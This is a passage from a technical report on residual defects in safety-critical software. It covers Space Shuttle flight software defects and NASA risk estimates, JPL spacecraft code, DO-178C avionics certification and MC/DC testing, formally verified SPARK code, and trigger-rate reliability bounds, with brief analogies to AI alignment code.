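The same fraction predicts about six such defects among the 300 still in the program in January 1986. Before the Shuttle returned to service in September 1988 (Orr's slides misprint the year as 1998), engineers found five in software that had already flown. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because most of the five were found in 1986 and may have been included in the analysis that produced the fraction. It is more informative that engineers found no more after the return to service, even though they were still finding less serious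 defects in old code. The fraction of defects that were critical had probably fallen because NASA and its contractors had spent more than two years looking specifically for dangerous ones.

Orr lists seven potentially fatal defects in software that had flown or been loaded for a launch:

| Found | What had to happen | Orr's estimate of the chance | Missions flown with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | A third engine fails about a second after the second | Less than 1 in 240 | 1 |
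| July 1984 | Two parts of the program run in the same cycle | 1 in 6 | None, but one launch attempt |
| March 1986 | An abort changes type within 1.5 seconds of a fuel transfer starting | Less than 1 in 240 | 24 |
| April 1986 | The crew enters an invalid number on a control display | About 1 in 1,000 | 14 |
| July 1986 | All three engines stop early, at particular speeds | About 1 in 10,000 | 24 |
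| October 1986 | A hardware fault occurs while computers are exchanging tasks | 1 in 18, given the hardware fault | 17 |
| April 1988 | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | 24 |

Five of the seven could cause harm only after some of the hardware had already failed, when the crew would have most needed the software to work.

The sources disagree slightly on the counts, even though this record is unusually complete. The National Research Council reports 16 severity-1 defects in released versions. It says that eight of them were in code that had flown, but elsewhere in the same chapter it says nine. Orr counts 17, including nine that had flown, and places three of those nine in dormant code. The sources also disagree about a defect in the data that the main program passed to the backup. The council's committee writes that the Shuttle flew with this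 defect, but Orr lists it as one that engineers caught before any flight.

### The computer lock-up of September 1981

In September 1981, a fuel spill delayed the second Shuttle flight, and its crew returned to Houston for more training. They were practising an emergency landing in Spain after a simulated failure of all three main engines when the computers running the main program froze and large Xs appeared on the displays. The crew switched to the backup after 10 seconds.

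The defect was in code that connected the propellant tanks of the large manoeuvring engines to the small steering jets. The code needed several passes to finish its work, and it used a case number to keep track of which instructions to run next. Orr describes what went wrong:

1. The second engine failure started the sequence.
2. The third failure came about a second later and restarted the sequence before it had finished setting up.
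3. The restarted code did not reset the case number, which now had an invalid value. No check rejected it.
4. The computer jumped to an unrelated part of the program and ran the instructions there.
5. These instructions corrupted the program status word, a record of what the computer should run next and which interruptions it should respond to. The corrupted record indicated an arithmetic overflow and turned on an interruption that is normally off.
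6. The operating system detected the interruption, logged it, restored the same corrupted record and immediately detected the interruption again. This loop repeated every 345 microseconds, and nothing else could run.

To trigger the defect, the two engine failures had to be between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds apart, a window of about half a second that ordinary testing would be very unlikely to hit. The defect had been present on the first Shuttle flight, and the simulator crew found it only because they happened to practise an extreme emergency with the right timing.

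The defect of July 1984 was much more likely to cause a failure. The program sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a device that separated the booster rockets and the external fuel tank from the Shuttle. New functions made it possible for two parts of the program to run in the same cycle and upset the timing of these commands. Engineers initially believed the device could handle this, but IBM raised the concern with NASA, and a test on real hardware in late August showed that it could not. With the launch only hours away, NASA stopped preparations and postponed it while programmers wrote and tested a fix.

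NASA had already tried to launch the Shuttle with this defect on 26 June, but the attempt ended six seconds before liftoff. If the Shuttle had lifted off, the timing error would have had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring. If it had occurred, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the backup after the main program tried to separate the boosters.

### NASA's estimates of the risk

Orr's analysis led NASA to add flight software to its probabilistic risk assessment, which combined the estimated chances of many possible accidents. For the first flight, NASA estimated a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would cause a catastrophe during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. The estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause was 1 in 12. For STS-133, one of the last flights, the estimates were 1 in 4,400 for a catastrophic software error during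 ascent and 1 in 90 for the overall risk.

Software thus accounted for about 2% of the total risk in both assessments, because NASA had reduced the other risks by a similar factor. The two software figures are defined slightly differently. The first already takes the ejection seats into account, so a catastrophic error must have been more likely than 1 in 600 on the first flight. Both figures are calculations rather than observed frequencies. No software error ever killed a crew, but 135 flights are too few to confirm a risk of 1 in 4,400, as a later section explains.

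### How the programmers found defects

IBM relied heavily on careful reading, and its programmers used Fagan inspections, a formal kind of code review. In *Shuttle Primary Computer System*, an interview with the development team, a member explains that the team decided very early to spend as much time as possible on design and coding, because preventing problems costs less than correcting them.

According to IBM's own figures, reported by the National Research Council, these early checks found about 80% of known errors before the company assembled a new release. Testing found another 18% before delivery, and the remaining 2% were found afterward. Jones gives a lower average, about 65%, for formal inspections alone. Like any measured removal efficiency, IBM's percentages are upper limits because they count only known errors, and some defects in this program stayed hidden for decades.

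Each contractor divided the work among groups under separate managers. One group made sure that the designs followed the requirements, another wrote the code, a third tested it, and a fourth assembled the release from approved parts only. According to Ogletree, testers at United Space Alliance had to assume that nobody had tested the changed code before, design their tests from the requirements, and run every changed segment on real flight computers. After delivery, engineers tested the software again in a NASA laboratory, and crews used it for training in a simulator. By Orr's count, this later testing and training exposed six of the 17 severity-1 defects in released code. The developers found ten, and a NASA subcontractor found one by reading the code.

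When someone found a defect, the developers did more than repair it. The National Research Council lists four steps:

1. Remove the defect.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Fix the weakness in the process that let it escape earlier checks.
4. Look for similar defects in the rest of the program.

After the lock-up, the developers searched the program for other code that needed several passes. They asked what would happen if such code restarted early, stopped early or received unexpected values, and later made these questions part of their regular inspections. Searching for a whole class of mistakes after finding one makes sense, because Hopkins and Hatton found that known defects are a good guide to where others will be.

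In March 1986, IBM found another dangerous defect in the same fuel-transfer code. The defect had flown on 24 missions, and the earlier audit was meant to catch exactly this kind of problem. Orr reports that a reviewer had apparently looked at the variable responsible and dismissed the problem because the requirements for two types of emergency were confusing. The audit had identified the right place in the code, but someone still had to judge whether the dangerous sequence of events could happen.

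### Mistakes that inspections and tests missed

Some of the defects that escaped are relevant to alignment code because they were not specific to spaceflight. In 1982, for example, programmers replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with a value that could be set for each mission. The program expected the value in g, but the requirements listed it in feet per second squared, where 0.05 g is about 1.61. Nobody converted the number, so the limit became 1.61 g, more than 30 times too high. In an emergency, this could have left the steering jets without fuel. IBM had inspected the change, which Orr calls "ultra simple", but released it without a test. A crew found the mistake in the simulator before the software flew.

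Another defect gave no visible sign. If an astronaut typed an invalid number for part of the steering system, the display correctly reported an illegal entry, but the program also used the number to write data into the wrong part of memory, where it could damage vital tables. The testers had tried illegal numbers and seen the correct message. They had even run all the relevant paths through the code, but the data they recorded did not show what was happening elsewhere in memory, so they had a reliable test oracle only for the display.

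A third defect had no effect until the configuration changed. In 1982, developers added a new type of emergency landing and left one check in a block of code that would no longer run when the check was needed. For more than four years, each mission's settings happened to keep the mistake harmless. In 1987, the settings for a future mission activated it, and the guidance failed during a crew's simulator training. The code had not changed since the earlier missions, so a tester who looked only at recent code changes would have had no reason to suspect it. AI developers also reuse old code with new configuration files, and they may learn little about the new settings from a long period without failures under the old ones.

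The National Research Council's committee criticised the Shuttle contractors for paying too little attention to unusual conditions. The contractors' inspections explicitly considered crew mistakes, hardware failures and software errors only for a few kinds of code. The committee cites a study by Herbert Hecht, who examined the problems reported in two Shuttle releases and found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. He concluded that handling these conditions better in design and early tests could prevent more than half of all failures and more than two thirds of the most serious ones.

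This approach has a practical limit because the number of possible emergencies is endless. Orr reports that the developers so set aside some of their tests for unusual scenarios and asked NASA to help choose them. They also had little testing capacity in the early years. Orr recalls that an 18-hour test took six or seven weeks to complete once, because he had three hours of computer time each weekend.

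NASA also flew with known defects. If a problem seemed acceptable, managers could issue a waiver and postpone the repair. One mission in 1992 had 50 waivers for the main program. Three covered errors that could in principle have been fatal, but only in circumstances that established procedures or the Shuttle's design were supposed to rule out. Postponing repairs may have been sensible, since every repair can introduce a new defect, but it means that engineers already knew about some of the residual defects.

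### Larger changes and an unstable workforce

The later releases had a low defect rate partly because they changed little. Ogletree describes an exception, a function that checked commands from a laptop before passing them to equipment in the Shuttle's cargo bay. It was the largest change in more than a decade to the part of the program that managed cargo and other equipment. The developers promised to deliver it in February 2001, fully tested and free of errors.

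The software was two months late. It reached the testers with more errors than expected, although they found many of them in time. Ogletree blames several decisions. NASA asked for a system that could handle 31 laptops, although the first mission would probably use only one. Reviewers kept adding requirements, and two displays meant to work alike behaved differently. Programmers wrote similar functions in different ways, so each one needed its own tests. By one measure, one module was three times as complex as the most complex one already in the program.

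The organisation had the highest possible rating for its development process and two decades of experience with the same program, but it still struggled with a change that would be small for many software companies. Ogletree explains that the process had become specialised for small, self-contained changes. A rate below 0.1 defects per KLOC is therefore a poor prediction for even an equally skilled team that writes a lot of new code quickly.

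Changes of contractor also caused difficulty. IBM's division became part of Loral, and United Space Alliance later took over the work. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a NASA presentation, reports that morale and workforce stability were at their worst between 1993 and 1998, as the aerospace industry consolidated. Experienced people are especially valuable in a program this old because some of them remember why the code works as it does. Any loss of quality is hard to see in the published averages, though. Ogletree's five-year figure includes the later part of the unstable period and is still below 0.1, but it excludes any defects from those years discovered after 2001.

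### The dispute over independent verification

After the Challenger accident, several official reviews recommended that NASA pay an outside company to check the software. Intermetrics did this for the main program and the backup. The Shuttle Program Office planned to end the arrangement by October 1992, arguing that the developers' own checks were adequate and that the extra safety did not justify the expense. All the outside checking cost only $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the software budget.

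The National Research Council's committee disagreed, and NASA decided to keep the outside checks permanently. The committee's examples included four severity-1 reports that Intermetrics had written about problems between the main and backup programs. One problem could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have destroyed the Shuttle if the crew had needed the backup during an emergency in the ascent. Each developer inspected its own program carefully, but neither examined the other's code beyond the description of how the two programs should communicate. An outside company that looked at both could see mistakes that neither developer would find.

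Intermetrics also found seven severity-1 errors in emergency scenarios, but this evidence is more ambiguous. Only one led to a formal defect report, and NASA waived the other six. This could mean that the company was finding mostly theoretical problems, but the committee thought the company was too constrained, because the Shuttle program controlled its budget and decided what it could investigate.

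A failure in May 1992 supports the committee's view. While a Shuttle crew was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite, the routine that calculated the engine firings could not find a solution. The program stored the Shuttle's position and velocity with high precision but used less precise numbers for the limits of the calculation. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before engineers found a workaround and sent a suitable value from the ground.

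Intermetrics had already built a tool to find mismatches of this kind, and it had identified more than 3,400 in the main program. But to save money, the program office restricted the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous routine. The committee thinks Intermetrics might well have found the defect if it had continued. In a sense, the mistake was in the requirements, which specified the precision of the numbers, so an IBM engineer could truthfully say that the company had coded the software properly. The committee found that inspectors mostly compared code with its requirements and seldom asked whether the requirements were right.

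The same incident shows how much a safety record depends on what is counted. According to the account that SLDinfo quotes, the last software problem to require a fix in orbit had occurred 24 years earlier. That period must include May 1992, so whoever made the count evidently did not count the workaround as a fix.

### Voyager and Galileo

NASA's robotic spacecraft carried much smaller programs, and their defect counts are less reliable. Bush worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates many of these spacecraft. She and her colleagues interviewed more than 150 people and searched old memos and failure reports to reconstruct the history of the laboratory's software. They obtained defect counts for the onboard software of Voyager, which explored the outer planets, and Galileo, a later mission.

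| Spacecraft software | New lines of code | Defects | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, before launch | 13,950 | 142 | 10.2 |
| Galileo, before launch | 27,790 | 218 | 7.8 |
| Both | 41,740 | 360 | 8.6 |

These densities can't be fairly compared with the Shuttle's far lower figures from the mid-1980s, because Bush counted problem reports from the beginning of system integration and testing, when engineers first put the parts together. Many of the defects would have been repaired before launch. The closest Shuttle figure is the 6.6 per KLOC from before its first flight, which also consists largely of errors that developers found in integrated software. By that measure, the early Shuttle software seems typical of spacecraft software. Bush also cites an Air Force report on 59 airborne, strategic and tactical systems with more than five million lines in total, which found 9.4 defects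 per KLOC.

JPL's ground software, which planned missions and processed data from spacecraft, had only 2.1 recorded defects per KLOC, about a quarter of the rate for flight software. It also cost far less, at $67 per line compared with $1,149. It would be surprising if programmers made so many fewer mistakes on much cheaper code, and Bush suggests that the difference may come from the records. Engineers reported problems with flight software carefully because everyone was watching the tests, while staff on ground projects repeatedly told her team that they had fixed many defects without recording them.

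She warns that all the densities are lower limits, because many defects went unreported and some failure reports were missing. JPL had no standard definition of a defect or a line of code, and her team often had to rely on engineers' memories of how large their programs were. Alignment code is closer to ground software in this respect, because most of it runs inside the company that wrote it. If researchers fix a mistake in a training script and start again without recording it, no one will be able to count it later.

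## Airliner software under DO-178C: requirements and results

Companies that write software for airliners have published far less about their defects than the Shuttle's engineers, who left detailed counts, although many more people depend on airliner software. Regulators judge this software mainly by how its developers worked, using a standard called DO-178C, which sets out a demanding process. There is only limited, indirect evidence of how many defects remain afterwards.

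### Five levels of software

The first version of DO-178 dates from 1982. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the older regulations had been written for hardware, so a committee of manufacturers, academics, aircraft customers and certifiers drew up guidelines for software. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), report that a revision came out in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. They write that DO-178C, completed in 2011, corrected errors and closed gaps but kept the same approach. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the DO-178C committee wanted to improve the text "without raising the bar", because DO-178B seemed to strike the right balance between effort and confidence. Most of the evidence on results concerns DO-178B,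 but because DO-178C was not meant to be stricter, that evidence probably applies fairly well to it too.

Regulators approve avionics software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. EASA, the European regulator, accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. It expects developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

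The level depends on the consequences of a failure. The aircraft's designers work out what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that the last two are often more serious than the function simply stopping. The table combines his account of the tolerable failure rates with counts of objectives from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing this kind of software.

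| Level | Worst result of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 5 |
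| E | No effect on safety | – | 0 | 0 |

An objective states what developers must achieve and leaves the method to them. For example, the software's requirements must agree with those of the larger system. An independent check is done by someone other than the person who wrote the item, or by a tool that does the same job. Level C has 36 more objectives than Level D. Level A has only 9 more than Level C, but the number that need an independent check rises by 25, so the higher levels differ mainly in who does the checking.

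The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple calculation. Rushby imagines 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, then 100 such failures are possible on each aircraft. If we are to expect none of them in the fleet's lifetime, each must be rarer than about once in a billion hours. Regulators still use this figure, although fleets are now much larger.

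The objectives all concern whether the software is correct, however, and none of them measures a failure rate. The higher levels only require developers to show more evidence of correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum. His answer, which relies on the probability that software contains no faults at all, is discussed with the calculations in the next section.

### Tracing requirements and checking tools

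Suppose that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help slow it after landing, may open only if the pilot has selected them and at least one main wheel is on the ground. (This invented rule is much simpler than a real one.) Under DO-178C, developers link this requirement to more detailed requirements, to the code that implements them and to the tests that check it. Engineers can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement. Code that nobody asked for could do harm in circumstances that nobody considered.

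Developers also have to guard against defects in their tools. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the computer, could introduce a defect that is invisible in the source. At Level A, developers therefore have to check any instructions they cannot trace directly to source code. The alternative is to qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it works. The evidence required is about as demanding as for flight software if the tool's output flies on the aircraft, and less demanding if the tool only checks developers' work and could at worst miss a defect. In alignment code, a training library would resemble a tool whose output flies, and an evaluation script would resemble a checking tool.

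Pothon explains that the committee moved the rules on tools into a separate document, DO-330, because the old rules were too hard to apply and too vague about how tools differ from flight software. Other industries can use DO-330 too. Confidence in a tool can also bring practical benefits. According to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025), Airbus improved the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12% by using CompCert, a compiler built with mathematical proof.

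### Testing each condition

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). When a decision combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

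The rule for the thrust reversers has the form A and (B or C), and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: pilot has selected reverse | B: left wheel on ground | C: right wheel on ground | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

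The extra tests can catch real mistakes. Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy Level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But if a programmer forgot the right wheel and wrote `A and B`, the code would pass both of those tests and fail Test 4.

MC/DC can still miss a simple defect. If the programmer leaves out the parentheses, the expression is evaluated as `(A and B) or C` in languages such as C and Python. The reversers would then open whenever the right wheel touched the ground, even if the pilot had not selected them. All four tests pass on this faulty code and achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true would still satisfy MC/DC and would reveal the defect.

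Rushby suggests that making tests exercise every branch of the code may have two benefits besides thorough testing. Because the tests must also come from the requirements, the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code. The rule also exposes code that no test can reach, which developers then have to explain or remove.

In a survey that the National Research Council cites, 59% of developers said that MC/DC rarely revealed errors, 12% said that it never did, and 75% called its cost in time and money substantial or nearly prohibitive. If Rushby is right about the detailed requirements, though, some of the benefit would come before testing, when people notice gaps while writing the requirements. Those defects would not be counted in the survey as errors that MC/DC revealed.

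### The missing defect rate

In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) looked for evidence that the standard worked, 22 years after it was published. He is an engineer at Verocel, a company that verifies avionics software. He found no publicly available defect rate for Level A software, no measured difference in defects between the levels and no evidence for the value of any individual objective. He doubts that the industry would release such data, or even that the data exist.

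The closest substitute he cites is the work of Andy German, who led a group that examined military avionics for the British Ministry of Defence. Daniels describes the software as that of the C-130J, a transport aircraft, though German's published figures appear to pool several projects. The analysts used static analysis tools and also read the code themselves, usually after its developers had finished testing it. They counted anomalies:

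| Language | Average anomalies per KLOC | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26–167 | 500 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 | – |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| PLM | 20 | – | – |
| Lucol | 12.5 | – | – |
| SPARK | 4 | – | – |

These are anomaly rates, not defect densities. An anomaly is anything in the code that breaks a rule or looks wrong to an analyst, such as a value stored twice without being used in between, or a branch that can never run. Many anomalies will never cause a failure. SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language, averages more anomalies per KLOC than the 2.5 defects per KLOC that Jones gives for delivered embedded software, but this doesn't mean SPARK programs are worse.

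German found that about 1% of anomalies had safety implications. The National Research Council, citing an earlier publication of the same work, writes that the anomalies in certified software included "many serious, safety-related defects". Both can be true in a large codebase. German puts the safety-critical code of a typical military aircraft at about 500,000 lines. At the average rate for Ada, that much code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them safety-related. If the same 1% held in every language, the density of safety-related anomalies would be about 0.25 per KLOC in Ada and 0.04 in SPARK. The share may differ between languages, because stricter ones could remove mostly harmless anomalies and leave the serious ones.

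The ranking of languages also needs caution. SPARK's tools already reject many of the flaws that static analysis detects, so an analyst will find fewer of them in the finished code. Teams that choose such a strict language may also be more careful. German's advice to avoid C in safety-critical software is sensible, but his table can't show how many defects a team would avoid by changing languages.

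His least favorable result for the standard is that software certified to Level A did not have a significantly lower anomaly rate than software certified to Level B. The National Research Council concludes that MC/DC, the main difference between the two levels, does not make testers much more likely to find the serious defects that remain. That may be right, but static analysis and testing tend to find different kinds of defects, so the extra testing could have removed some that the analysts would never have counted. Level A software might also be harder to write, in which case similar anomaly rates could mean that the additional work compensated for the difficulty.

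German's group also found surprising amounts of dead code in software certified to both levels. This is harder to explain, because measuring coverage is supposed to reveal code that never runs. Perhaps some developers did not apply the standard fully, or evaluators accepted weak explanations. The National Research Council reports that organisations evaluating software under DO-178B had reached very different verdicts. A certificate therefore shows that an evaluator was satisfied, which is weaker evidence than a count of the remaining defects.

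Careful reading seems to have found more problems than coverage measurements did. In German's experience, people reading the code found about 60% of anomalies, which is close to the average for formal inspections in ordinary software. George Romanski and Mike DeWalt reached a similar result in a study for the FAA, using problem reports from 13 projects with 250,000 lines of code. In these projects, engineers had reconstructed missing documents, such as requirements, from existing programs. Engineers found 77% of the problems by examining the work themselves, and testing and coverage analysis found the rest. The problems included faulty comments and documents, so the study does not provide a defect density for the code.

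### Code written to be provably correct

Better numbers exist for software built with SPARK, though the best-documented case comes from banking. Ross (2005), in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the methods of Praxis, the British company that created the language. Praxis reported fewer than one error per 10,000 delivered lines (0.1 per KLOC), about the same rate as in the modified code of later Shuttle releases.

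Its programmers first wrote down what a program should do in Z, a mathematical notation that makes contradictions and ambiguities easier to find. They then wrote the program in SPARK, with a formal statement of each function's intended result next to the code. Ross gives the example of a function that should calculate (A + B) × C, but the programmer leaves out the parentheses and writes A + B × C. The checking software compares the code with the formal statement and finds the mismatch without running the program. This kind of check would also catch the missing parentheses in the rule for the thrust reversers, which four well-chosen tests could miss. It would miss the error if the formal statement contained the same mistake.

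The banking project produced a program of about 100,000 lines for Mondex, which made payment cards. The program issued the digital certificates that proved a card's applications were genuine, so a failure could have allowed large-scale forgery. Writing the specification took nearly a year, a quarter of the project. Mondex's managers wondered why they had not seen any code. Testing then took 34% of the contract time, near the low end of the usual range.

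Praxis had promised to fix any departure from the specification free of charge in the first year. Four defects came up, a rate of 0.04 per KLOC. Three were trivial, and the fourth took two days to fix. For projects without formal methods, Ross gives estimates of 2 to 10 defects per KLOC.

However, the guarantee determined what counted as a defect, so if the specification was wrong, implementing it correctly would not have added to the total. One year is also a short time for a program that ran on a central computer at a single company. If that year revealed only 12% of the delivered defects, as in Jones's data for products with one user, Praxis delivered about 33 defects, or 0.33 per KLOC. This would still be an excellent result, but it is eight times the published rate.

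Ross also reports the company's claim that its defect rate was at least 50 times, and perhaps 1,000 times, better than the industry standard. If the upper figure were right, the industry would deliver about 100 defects per KLOC. That is about as many as programmers introduce before any testing, so the comparison is probably unfair to other companies.

It is unclear how widely such methods can be used. Praxis had about 100 employees and sometimes charged 50% more than the usual daily rate. According to Ross, nobody had yet managed to apply formal methods to very large projects. Formal methods also require a specification precise enough to reason about, and nobody has one for the behaviour of a trained model.

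### The accident record

When Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger aircraft to a software failure. He calls this safety record "a comforting and surprising result". Rushby had earlier said that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software failure.

Certified software still had defects. The National Research Council describes several incidents from 2005. In one, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, a computer controlling the fuel on an Airbus A340 began to fail. A second computer was working correctly, but faulty logic in the software kept the failing one in charge. One engine lost power and another began to fluctuate before the pilot landed safely in Amsterdam.

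In August that year, a Boeing 777 out of Perth warned its pilot that it was both flying too fast and about to stall, two conditions that normally can't occur together. One of its accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, had failed earlier, and the unit that used it had recorded the failure. Because of a software defect, the unit did not check that record again after its power was switched off and on. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He eventually regained control and returned to Perth. Like the Shuttle's lock-up in 1981, this failure required a hardware fault and an unusual restart.

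Software on the ground has also failed. In 2004, a countdown timer in a Californian air traffic control centre reached zero and shut down the system controllers used to speak to aircraft. The FAA knew about the defect and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a repair was ready, but they did not follow the order. A backup system failed within a minute of taking over. Aircraft came too close together at least five times, and onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented an accident.

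The clean record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Daniels looked at a collection of computer-related incidents and found that in most of them the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. His example is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The National Research Council mentions several accidents in which software worked as designed but surprised the pilots. It also writes that a correctly configured altitude warning system would almost certainly have prevented a 1997 crash in Guam that killed 200 people. A count of coding defects would leave out all of these cases.

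The same question arose, with much worse consequences, after the statements by Rushby and Daniels. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. MCAS did what its designers had specified, but they were wrong to give it so much control based on one sensor. Counting only software that violates its requirements can therefore leave out both crashes, even though people could reasonably blame the software for them.

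DO-178C is poorly suited to preventing such accidents because it takes the system's requirements as its starting point. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the standard's implicit argument for why software that meets its objectives should be safe. They found that the argument depends on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If those are wrong, developers can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a dangerous program.

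### Why the record is good

The simplest explanation for the record is that the standard works. Rushby finds this plausible, since its objectives reflect long experience and developers carry them out diligently. But he names other features of the industry that could explain much of the record. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings shape later rules. New generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, and all airliners are fundamentally similar. A small number of companies write most of the software, and many have decades of experience and a strong safety culture.

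The aircraft's design also protects it from bad software. Certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so designers add backups and limit what each system can do. Pilots add further protection. Daniels suspects that the industry has relied less on automation than it supposes, and points to the pilot of the Boeing 777, who took over when the automation failed. He fears that crews are becoming less able to do this. If he is right, accidents could increase even if the software had no more defects than before.

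Oversight is another possible cause, though its role is ambiguous. The FAA delegates much of the checking to company engineers it approves. This looks like a conflict of interest, but Rushby reports the counterargument that these engineers know the systems better than outsiders could and that the arrangement puts more people on oversight.

A comparison with computer security suggests that certification alone is not enough. The National Research Council examined the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying software security, and found no evidence that certified products had fewer vulnerabilities. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before it was certified, apparently because programmers had analysed likely attacks and run static analysis tools on the code.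 A member of the council's committee had worked on this at Microsoft, so the account is not fully independent. The Common Criteria evaluation also concentrated on documents and security features, whereas DO-178B requires developers to test and review the code closely. The failure of the Common Criteria is therefore weak evidence about DO-178B, but it does show that a certificate can cost a great deal without reducing defects.

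These explanations could all be partly true. The accident record cannot show how much each one matters, because airliners have nearly always had all of these protections at once. An AI company that adopted DO-178C's objectives would not automatically gain aviation's slow pace of change, accident investigators or pilots.

### What each level costs

The higher levels require much more work from developers. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduces productivity figures from a report on aviation radio systems, which describes them as industry experience. The last column shows the effort needed for 100 KLOC at those rates, assuming 220 working days a year.

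| Level | Lines of code per person per day | Person-years for 100 KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 38–152 |
| B | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | 25–64 | 7–18 |

The ranges overlap, so an efficient team at Level A can work faster than a slow one at Level B. At the midpoints, though, Level A takes nearly twice as much effort per line as Level B and about six times as much as Level D. In Koopman's experience, good teams write up to 16 lines a day of software that is mission-critical but not life-critical. The Shuttle's programmers, who also maintained a large amount of support software, were slower than any of these.

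Some additional checks cost little compared with development. German puts the average cost of independent static analysis at less than $13 million per aircraft, under 0.4% of the development cost. The analysis found anomalies that even Level A testing had missed.

Companies that want to save money argue that some of the objectives are unnecessary. Daniels worries that, since nobody knows why the standard works, companies could drop an objective that matters and learn of the mistake from an accident. He proposes an experiment with open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to Level D. A second would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, while the researchers recorded how many defects each step found and how much effort it took. The experiment would miss any defects that the standard prevents by making developers write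 detailed requirements before they write code. But it would measure the difference between the levels, and Daniels could find no such measurement in 2014.

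## From residual defects to the probability of failure

Two programs with the same number of residual defects can fail at very different rates, because some defects cause failures on ordinary inputs and others only under a combination of events that may never occur. A regulator who wants fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours therefore needs to know more than the number of defects. Researchers have worked out the maximum failure rate for a given number of defects and a given amount of use. They have also shown that no practical amount of testing can confirm the failure rates required of airliners.

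### Trigger rates

A defect's trigger rate is how often normal use of the program would set it off. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, define it as the combined probability, per unit of time, of all the inputs that activate the defect. A defect can therefore have different trigger rates for different users. For instance, the trigger rate of the mistake in `preferred` depends on how often raters give equal scores.

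A program's failure rate is roughly the sum of the rates at which its defects cause failures. A program with a hundred of the rare defects in Adams's IBM data, each causing one failure in about 5,000 years, would fail about once in 50 years. A program with a single defect that causes a failure every day would fail about 18,000 times as often.

Defects that are triggered often tend to be found first, so early repairs usually improve a program the most. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan that tracked one program's probability of failure per input as its defects were removed. Two repairs reduced the probability from 98% to 0.26%, a factor of nearly 400. The next three reduced it only to 0.077%, a factor of about 3.

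In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) proposed two criteria for releasing Shuttle software, which treat the number of defects separately from the failure rate. A statistical model should predict both that fewer than one failure remains to be discovered and that the next failure will come after the mission ends. In his examples, one release needed 57 months of continuous running to meet the first criterion, while another met the second for an eight-day mission at every point he plotted. His model assumes that a release has no failures left if it has run for years without a new report. This seems too optimistic, because in Orr's record engineers were still finding old Shuttle defects decades later.

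### The Bishop–Bloomfield bound

Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to calculate an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate without knowing any of the trigger rates. They assume that the pattern of inputs is stable, that developers notice every failure and immediately repair the defect that caused it, and that a repair does not affect the other defects.

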